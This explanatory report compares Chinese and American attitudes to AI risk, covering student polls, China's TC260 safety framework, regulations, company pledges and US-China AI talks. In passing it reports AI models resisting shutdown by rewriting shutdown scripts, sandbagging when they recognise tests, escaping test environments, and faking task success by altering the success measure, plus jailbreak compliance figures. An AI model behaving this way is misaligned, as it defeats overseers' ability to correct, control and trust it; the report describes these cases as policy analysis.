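Most information about Chinese opinion comes from people who are better educated than average. For *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. They recruited the students through private online forums at each university and paid them 3 to 20 yuan. Many of the questions were based on American polls from 2022 and 2023, so the results can be roughly compared with American opinion.

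| Question | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Would you support pausing large-scale AI development "for at least six months worldwide"? | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes, 6% no | 70% yes, 21% no (Rethink Priorities) |
| Will AI one day be more intelligent than humans? | 50% yes, 33% no | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
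| Could AI "eventually pose a threat to the human race"? | 17% yes, 64% no | 44% thought extinction by AI very or somewhat likely (YouGov) |
| Where does AI rank among possible causes of extinction? | Last | Last |

The students were clearly less worried about extinction and less willing to pause. But the two groups differ in age and education, and the polls did not always offer the same answer choices. The last row shows that the Americans also ranked AI below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, so people can think AI might well cause extinction and still consider several other causes more likely.

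Support for safety rules depends heavily on what is proposed. In a separate Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, which Zeng runs, only 27% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but 91% wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in social services. Many Chinese people apparently want the state to supervise AI without stopping its development, which is also the state's position.

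Cross-national polls show the same optimism. In a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 78% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. In 2024, the figures were 83% and 39%. Someone who likes translation apps but fears superintelligence could agree with that statement. Ipsos surveys people in China online, and its sample there is more urban and educated than the population.

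Censorship can distort such polls because people may hide opinions that could get them into trouble, and Corvino and Li's respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. This is a reason to discount the 85% support for regulation, which matches official policy. The same perhaps applies to the 61% who doubted that AI would be safe without cooperation between China and the United States, since that view also matches official policy. Respondents were probably more honest about extinction, because the government had no clear position on it in April 2024.

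When Corvino and Li asked the students which AI risk concerned them most, 27% chose surveillance or loss of privacy, more than chose any other risk. This suggests that the students did not simply give the answers officials would like. Existential risk was the second most common choice, so a minority of students worried about it a great deal, even though most did not believe in it.

Censorship also affects what people know. A student who has read little about Chinese models misbehaving may sincerely think they are safe, and an anonymous poll would not correct for that. Asking the same questions again could still be informative, especially since the student survey predates the 2026 incidents and the *Qiushi* essay.

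### How Western leaders talk about extinction

Chinese and Western scientists differ much less over the risk of extinction from AI than American scientists and Chinese ministers do. Yao and Xue signed the same warning as Bengio and Hinton. People who conclude that the West fears extinction and China does not are often comparing American scientists with Chinese ministers.

Several Western leaders have been more explicit than Ding or Xi. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The next month Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he told people not to lose sleep over it. In November Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, spoke about people misusing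 AI rather than AI escaping control, saying that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence.

Trump has been much more dismissive. On 21 September 2026 he insisted that robots would not attack people any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). By late November he sounded less certain and said of superintelligence, "It may be too super." Even so, China's president has recently spoken about loss of control more seriously than America's has, although Western leaders spoke more plainly about it in 2023.

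Sunak and Harris both left office within 15 months of their warnings, and their successors had other priorities. Xi's warning is vaguer, but he will probably stay in power longer, and Chinese officials have to study and repeat what he says.

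## Do Chinese rules and companies act on the fear of losing control?

The AI Safety Governance Framework helps show whether Xi's worry about losing control of AI has reached working regulators. TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, has published the framework every September since 2024. The committee writes many of the technical standards that Chinese AI companies have to meet.

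### One framework in three versions

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among 26 risks, in a group of "ethical" risks that also includes discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. The committee warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. It did not list AI that deceives its testers or improves itself. The first countermeasure for ethical risks was to filter training data and check outputs, which might make a model less biased but would do little to stop it copying itself.

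Version 2.0 kept this scenario and gave it a more alarming beginning. China Daily quotes a warning that AI might make sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence, then gather resources, replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. That resembles an intelligence explosion, although the passage does not attribute the leaps to AI improving itself. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* notes that the committee also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles.

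The remedies also became more specific. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that people were to keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers should consider "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch works well on a system that has malfunctioned, but is less useful against one that has learned to disable it.

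TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, the committee wrote that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement. It added that the question of whether the technology will outrun human prediction and control "demands attention and vigilance", in the English wording that MIRI quotes.

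Deception now appears as well. The committee warns that models may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. It gives three kinds of case from industry reports:

- A model told to shut down kept working, for example by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script.
- Models that recognised a test deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
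- Models broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to raise their scores.

The last case closely resembles the July attack on Hugging Face, though the committee names no company.

In the first version, the committee treated disobedience only as a distant ethical possibility. By the third, it had listed disobedience among the technical flaws of existing models, next to hallucination. This matters in practice because a regulator can check whether an existing model behaves differently when there are signs it is being watched, but can't test for what AI might become in 20 years.

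However, the committee still calls promoting AI innovation its first priority in version 3.0, and it still lists foreign export controls among the risks. Its evidence of misbehaviour seems to come largely from failures that foreign developers and researchers made public. If American companies published less about their models, Chinese regulators would lose one of their main reasons for concern.

None of the three versions is law. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", which overstates its authority. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls it guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick when supervising companies. A developer that ignored it would break no rule but might face a tougher inspection later.

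Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, and there is some evidence for this. Four months after version 1.0, the committee drafted a list of standards needed to implement it, and within a year some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. But labels are easy to specify, while a standard on deception would need a reliable test for deception, which nobody has yet.

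Sheehan and Singer also conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese readers. The committee launched version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China presented a different AI initiative. That makes the framework better evidence of official thinking than a speech at Davos, because regulators had less reason to write it to impress foreigners.

### What binding rules require

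China's binding rules are older than its official interest in losing control of AI, and they mostly serve other purposes.

| Instrument | Date | Main content | Relevance to losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Public services able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register | Officials can delay a release |
| Labelling rules | In force September 2025 | AI-generated content must carry visible and hidden labels | Slight |
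| Revised Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | A new clause on AI development and safety | No new legal requirements |
| Guidelines on AI agents | Issued May 2026 | Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Direct, but guidelines rank below formal regulations |

Under the 2023 measures, the Cyberspace Administration can hold up a model's release, as it did for months with Baidu's ERNIE. But the measures exempt models not offered to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore use an unregistered model to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. American federal rules don't restrict such internal work either.

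The tests themselves are mostly about content. The 31 risks in the main testing standard, which the committee issued in 2024 and replaced with a very similar national standard in 2025, fall into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial wrongdoing, such as breach of copyright | 5 | 20 |
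| Violations of personal rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 |

A developer needs at least 2,000 questions, and at least 400 must concern core socialist values. This group includes violence and pornography as well as subversion and separatism, so not all of its questions are political in the narrow sense. Another set of at least 500 questions checks whether the model refuses when it should. No group covers hacking, weapons design, self-replication or deception of operators. In the 2024 standard, the committee told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware and biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

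Officials acknowledge some of the gaps. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre said China urgently needed routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak model guardrails. These tests would make models harder to sabotage or misuse, but would not necessarily catch a model that pursued aims of its own.

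Another official expert, Li Yangchun, described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Officials can hardly examine that many closely, so much of the system must depend on what companies find and choose to report.

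The guidelines on agents come closest to addressing loss of control. According to The Straits Times, the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk alongside data poisoning and software flaws.

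"Losing control" of AI could mean something quite ordinary. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), finds no established Chinese definition of the phrase. It distinguishes between a machine that stops following its rules and people who can no longer manage it. A purchasing agent that orders the same part a thousand times is out of control in the first sense, but a clerk can switch it off. An agent that hides what it is doing may escape control in the second sense, because nobody knows there is anything to stop. Being able to block an agent and undo its work would help in both cases, but only if someone notices in time.

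*AI Safety in China #23* reports that a major standards body has issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but they mention the risks of the most advanced models only briefly.

A comprehensive AI law could go further. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not 2025. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, said China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. But research is an early stage, and the foreign ministry does not write domestic law. Until such a law exists, there is no statute that could include proposals like Zhou Hui's for a power to suspend extremely risky AI.

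A workable system needs both tests for dangerous capabilities and the power to stop a release. Britain's AI Security Institute runs such tests but cannot stop a release. China's Cyberspace Administration can stop a public release, but it mainly tests what models say. It could add tests for dangerous capabilities without building a new licensing system, which is an advantage if officials decide to use it.

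### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's counterpart to the British institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, does not fill the gap either. A group of well-connected experts launched it in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), names Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying as leading figures. The association is centred on Tsinghua University and uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number.

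The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the think tank that ranked loss of control a medium-low priority. Singer and colleagues were most surprised by another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, which had done little work on international AI policy. They suggest it may provide administrative support or advocate for industrial development. The association's Chinese name, unlike its English one, lists development before safety.

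Its main job is to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Singer and colleagues found its leaders' claim of government support credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government.

They judge that the experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe, while the government backs them mainly because it wants a part in global discussions. The association's design fits that judgement. It has respected scientists who speak good English, whom the government would need if it wanted a seat at meetings. It lacks the engineers, computing power and right of access to models that the government would also have provided if it had urgently wanted to know what Chinese models could do.

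Still, an organisation founded for diplomacy can change policy at home. Singer and colleagues think its experts may already have influenced Xi's language, and scientists sent abroad to discuss catastrophe will probably tell their government more about it when they return.

### What the companies have promised and published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks setting thresholds above which the risks from their most advanced models would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Later signatories, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, brought the total to 20.

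None of the three published such a framework by the February 2025 deadline. In December 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind, none of them Chinese. Several signatories outside China had also broken their promise to publish one.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, made safety commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, try to make their own models misbehave before release, and study the risks of advanced AI. But the pledge did not require them to define a level of danger at which they would stop, so a company could keep every promise and still race to develop advanced AI.

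A company that publishes no safety test results may still be running tests. In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for "frontier risks" such as self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results. If the report is right, people at the company took these dangers seriously enough to test for them. But outsiders can't tell how hard the tests were, or whether DeepSeek would have delayed a model that did badly.

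The most detailed public work comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI that sets two kinds of limit. A "red line" marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that a model has some of the abilities needed to cause it.

The laboratory judges how close a model is to a line by considering the model's capabilities, the source of the threat and the deployment environment. For example, a model that can copy its own files to another computer would be much more dangerous with control of a company's servers than in a sealed test environment.

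The laboratory tested Chinese and Western models in seven areas. None crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line in hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line in self-replication or strategic deception, and most models crossed it in persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons.

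In February 2026 the laboratory updated five of the areas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), adding harder hacking scenarios and tests of whether one model could persuade another. Both rounds of testing came before the models of autumn 2026, so the reassuring results on hacking and AI research are out of date. The laboratory also has no authority to make Alibaba or Moonshot follow its limits.

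### How Chinese and Western companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence, asks a panel of experts to grade Chinese and Western companies. The grades cover risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and plans for controlling much stronger AI.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
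|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D− |

The main divide in the December 2025 grades was between three American companies and everyone else. Zhipu and DeepSeek received the same grade as xAI and Meta, which have more money and computing power and far more freedom to publish. That weakens any claim that American companies as a group take safety more seriously than Chinese ones. No company in either country scored above a D on its plans for controlling much stronger AI.

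The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so DeepSeek would get little credit for any tests it did not publish. The institute recognised that Chinese companies must follow national rules on labelling and incident reporting, which gave them some accountability even where they published little. The grades are also a year old, and companies on both sides have since released much stronger models.

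Testing models directly avoids the disclosure problem. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common method of bypassing safeguards on several models. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre had reason to make a Chinese rival look bad, but AI Safety in China reports that a Chinese body, CAICT, also found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

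These results concern misuse by people, so they are weak evidence about loss of control. Looser safeguards can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models were less useful.

Fewer loss-of-control incidents have been publicly reported for Chinese models than for American ones, partly because Chinese companies publish less. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 went beyond the limits of a British test environment, so a Chinese model has now shown the behaviour described in TC260's list of foreign cases.

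The American companies with the best grades have not stopped either. In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026), the commentator Zheng Youde finds it odd that the companies warning about loss of control are still competing to build stronger models. He accepts that the warnings are based on real incidents, but thinks they may also help the companies compete. An American could reasonably have similar doubts about Chinese companies that sign safety pledges but publish no results.

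### Do Chinese laboratories leave alignment to the Americans?

Martin Chorzempa offers a different explanation for the thin public record. He argues that Chinese laboratories, as fast followers, leave alignment work to American companies and adopt the results later. On this view, they may care about safety but see no reason to pay for research that someone else will publish.

A company with few chips does have an incentive to wait until others have found out which methods work, because it can save a lot by doing so. Yao Shunyu of Tencent has described Chinese research in similar terms. Zheng also sees a division of labour. He credits China with experience in registration, testing, standards and labelling, and America with strengths in evaluating advanced models, alignment research and safety controls.

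Safety research may also be unprofitable. Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, told Zhang Jing (2026) in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* that a serious failure might occur in one case out of 10,000, and that finding it could cost a lot of money and earn little. A company under commercial pressure would be tempted to let a richer rival look for it.

But Ma himself is evidence against the broad version of the claim. His team studies how AI could improve itself safely, at the same state-backed institute whose software found more than 100 new neural network designs in 2025. In his experiments, an AI sometimes reported that it had completed a task when it had instead changed how success was measured. He says older alignment methods, which use large amounts of data to keep a model's answers acceptable, work poorly on agents that act on their own. Yet he considers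 talk of an AI apocalypse exaggerated, so people can evidently do this work without fearing extinction.

Other Chinese researchers are working on loss of control. Concordia's newsletter describes papers on measuring the risk of agents copying themselves and on defending models against malicious retraining. Within weeks of the July attack, Sina's *AI失控能否被提前观测？* (2026) reported that a Tsinghua team had proposed a framework for predicting when AI would get out of control.

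Universities and state-backed laboratories do nearly all of this work, so Chorzempa's claim fits Chinese companies much better than China as a whole. In America, the companies that build the strongest models also do much of the best-known alignment research, so their safety teams can study a model before its release. A Tsinghua researcher who wants to study a DeepSeek model may have to wait until the company publishes the weights.

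Companies also can't import safety as easily as they import a training method. Engineers can use a published technique to try to make a model more honest, but they still have to test whether it worked on their particular model.

Following American laboratories will become riskier as Chinese companies automate their own research. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If Zhipu developed a self-training model in its own way, it might run into problems that no American laboratory had yet solved. American companies might also keep secret their best methods for supervising automated research, because those methods would help rivals automate research too.

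If Chorzempa is right about the companies, an American slowdown could make Chinese AI safer, provided American labs used the time to do alignment research and published it. Chinese developers would then have better alignment methods and fewer new capabilities to copy.

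## What has each government conceded in AI diplomacy?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other about accidents and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Neither had promised the other that it would build AI more slowly, give up a particular model or let foreign inspectors into a data centre. The agreements are evidence of a government's concern about AI only if it gave up something to make them, such as an option it might have used, a secret it wanted to keep or a position it had defended.

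| Date | Step | Cost to the United States | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI risks | Almost none | Accepting a text drafted by an American ally |
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Almost none | Almost none |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | None, since it was already American policy | Small |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold AI talks | Treating China as an equal | Almost none |
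| 2026 | China leads a new World AI Cooperation Organization | None | Money and staff, but no limits on Chinese AI |
| September 2026 | Washington summit sets up a dialogue and an incident channel | Little until an incident happens | Little until an incident happens; accepting a narrow, two-country arrangement |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting discusses human control, including (by the American account) of military decisions | Little beyond existing Pentagon rules | Unclear, since China's official account omits military decisions |

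### From Bletchley to the nuclear statement

At the British AI summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they set no limits and arranged no inspections, so none of them had to change anything. The next day, a smaller group of governments backed a plan to test models before release. China was not in the group, but most of the members were American allies, so China's absence is only weak evidence that it opposed testing.

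American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first government talks devoted to AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a two-year halt in official engagement on AI safety before the two countries agreed to resume it.

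The most specific promise came between those two rounds of talks, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so it gave up nothing. China had made no equivalent public pledge, and two months earlier it had declined to endorse a broader international document on military AI in Seoul. China therefore conceded more than the United States did, but probably not much, because the Party already opposes letting a machine or a general launch missiles without its permission.

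The promise also does not cover much of the danger. Suppose an AI system analyses radar data and wrongly reports an incoming attack, and a president has ten minutes to respond. A person would still decide, but based on the machine's mistake. Neither country can easily check what software the other uses in its early-warning system.

In February 2025, China signed a statement at the Paris AI summit that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement was not binding and dealt only lightly with catastrophic risks, so China conceded little by signing, and America's refusal is better evidence of its dislike of international rules than of its views on loss of control.

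### Two accounts of each summit

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to reopen government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, described the countries as "two leading AI powers", a welcome status for China, which is behind. The two governments had different ideas of what the summit was for. According to Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the US promoted deals afterwards, while China promoted a doctrine.

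The two governments' accounts of the next two summits also differ. The American account comes mainly from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account comes from Xinhua's list of eight outcomes in September and its official account of the Shenzhen meeting.

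| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: the talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next by November | An "AI dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next in November |
| September: terminology | Both sides will call AI "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
| September: incidents | A communication channel | A communication channel |
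| November: military AI | Humans must be involved in military decisions | Not mentioned |
| November: AI in general | Bessent stresses keeping America's lead | The two countries should coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control |

The dialogue and the channel appear in both accounts, so they are the safest points to treat as agreed. The new terminology looks more like something Trump wanted and Xi did not bother to dispute. Xinhua used the Chinese term for "superintelligence" in its Shenzhen report, but only when paraphrasing Trump.

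### What the incident channel would cost

If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, the channel would let Washington explain before Beijing concluded that it was under attack. Something similar happened to Australia, a US ally, in June 2026, when a model in an internal OpenAI exercise got into non-public parts of a government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

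Nobody outside the two governments knows whether such an incident would have to be reported. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of what counts as a serious incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Chen Yixin's security service, which tends to suspect an enemy behind every danger, might not believe an American explanation even if it arrived in time.

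China would usually give up more than the United States by sending an honest warning. American companies already publish some of their failures, so Washington would often be telling Beijing something the press was about to report. Chinese officials would have to tell a rival about an accident that their own public might never hear of. Doing so would be much better evidence of concern than agreeing to set up the channel. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still talking about establishing the channel, so it may not have been working yet.

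The two militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought such steps mattered even without a breakthrough, because working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### Has the dialogue met?

Neither government has publicly reported a separate session of the dialogue since the September summit. Whether the dialogue has ever met depends on whether one counts the trade negotiations held the weekend before the summit, where officials discussed AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described those exchanges as candid and constructive. A few days later, Xinhua reported that the "next round" would take place in November, which suggests that it counted those talks as the first.

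On 8 October, a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). Neither government had announced a date by 17 November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents did discuss AI there two days later, but a conversation between presidents is a poor substitute for one between people who test models. Officials may also have met in private.

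Thorbecke argued before the summit for keeping AI talks separate from the economic contest, so that neither side could use existential risks as bargaining chips. But the governments linked the two. The talks grew out of trade negotiations, and the treasury secretary speaks for the American side, so a dispute over tariffs could easily interrupt them.

Bessent described a more substantial agenda. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This could be a concession by Washington, because describing how American evaluators look for dangerous behaviour may also reveal what they tend to miss. The administration had not yet published its own testing framework. China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing.

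### Shenzhen and military decisions

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He said both that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. These two versions of the agreement would have very different consequences.

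The broad version would be a large concession for both countries. It might rule out drones that choose their own targets after losing radio contact, and perhaps missile defences that must fire faster than a person can react. The narrow version would require them to give up almost nothing, since neither government wants a computer to start a war over Taiwan. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

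According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication, guard against AI's *anquan* risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. He may have meant weapons, but he had used nearly the same words about AI in general since 2023. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's account, it is safer to treat the military agreement as an American description of a private conversation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had also agreed on "minimum guardrails", but it did not list any, and the phrase appears in neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's.

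Trump's public remarks that day make a wider agreement less likely. He told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled AI's development, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had also further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

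### Why both governments rejected a slower pace

The proposals to pace AI in September tested both governments, because accepting them would have cost far more than agreeing to talk. Neither accepted.

China's foreign ministry answered Amodei by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Beijing could reasonably see his proposal as containment, since it asked China to agree to slow down while he also wanted tighter export controls and as large a lead as possible for the democracies. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, says in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, after spending years catching up in a technology it considers central to its sovereignty.

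The suspicion predated Amodei's essay. Asia Times (2026) reported that when news of the planned AI talks emerged in July, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted them because it feared losing the race. Before the essay was published, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, also warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Xi said in July that countries should not overstretch the concept of national security or put their own security above that of others. Chinese diplomats often use such language about export controls.

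This suspicion is well founded, because American officials do use national security to justify keeping chips from China. But the suspicion can also be a convenient excuse. If containment were Beijing's only objection, it should welcome a verifiable slowdown that bound America equally.

On 8 December, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether Beijing agreed with Amodei, who had opposed a pause by America alone but said that countries should act if they could build a global, verifiable one that included China. Mao Ning, a ministry spokeswoman, didn't say yes or no. She replied that China supported deeper discussion of AI safety at the United Nations and timely improvements to measures against loss of control, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026). Her tone was much milder than the ministry's in September, which supports the view that the earlier anger was largely about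 how Amodei had written about China. Her evasion also suggests that removing the insult would not be enough to win China's agreement. However, a spokeswoman could hardly have announced such a large policy change in reply to a reporter, so her answer doesn't rule out interest among more senior officials.

Trump had two reasons to refuse a slowdown. He called fears of extinction by AI a "hoax", and he said during Xi's visit to Washington that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The first reason would make any slowdown pointless, whatever China offered. The second is about relative position, as China's is. The government that is ahead worries that new limits will end its lead, and the one behind worries that they will make that lead permanent. The same slowdown could not do both, but each government can refuse it because of the outcome it fears.

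Refusing Amodei's proposal did not necessarily mean rejecting his concerns. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted in The News International, sees more common ground between Amodei and Beijing than people might assume, citing the latest version of China's safety framework. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that either government is ready for a real loss-of-control incident.

### What China wants from the United Nations

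China usually responds to American proposals by saying that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Beijing may sincerely want shared rules and think every country should have a say, because an AI that escaped control could harm all of them. Or it may want influence it cannot yet get from its models. In the General Assembly, China can win votes from developing countries that have little stake in America's lead.

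Both readings fit much of the record. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the UN General Assembly, and in July the United States supported a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI. This was real cooperation, but neither resolution restricted any laboratory. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, at its Shanghai conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the developing world. These countries may get training and computing power they could not otherwise afford, and China gains friends and users for its technology.

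The clearest recent statement of what Beijing wants such bodies to do appeared on the *Qiushi* website on 27 November. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) repeats Qing Yuan's main proposals from earlier that month. It also calls for helping developing countries, letting each country choose how to govern AI, and opposing overstretched claims of national security. If the world adopted all these proposals, America would come under pressure to relax its export controls, while China could keep regulating its companies as it does now.

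This programme fits the pursuit of influence better, because China has not paired it with a major concession. It could, for example, invite United Nations experts to test its strongest models, or require its own developers to be more open without waiting for any foreign government. Thorbecke cites a Concordia AI finding that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

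China's dialogue with America is some evidence that Beijing wants more than to lead the developing world, since private talks about accidents would do little for that goal. On 28 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China was changing its position, given that the new arrangement was narrow, involved two countries and seemed closer to American ideas. Guo Jiakun repeated that the United Nations was the main channel but said that China was also willing to talk to America directly, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). The talks also give China recognition as America's equal, so it benefits even from this concession.

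### What America offers while it is ahead

American offers deserve the same suspicion. Washington proposes bilateral talks, where it would not face a majority of developing countries, and it wants to discuss testing and accidents but not chips. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and his offers would leave that lead intact.

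If China were six months ahead in AI and a Chinese company proposed that everyone slow down while China kept sole control of the machines needed to make advanced chips, few people in Washington would see the proposal as a neutral safety measure. An American offer would be more convincing if it risked part of the US lead, for example by opening American data centres to inspection first, or by easing some chip controls in return for limits that both sides could verify. Neither step is on the public agenda for the dialogue.

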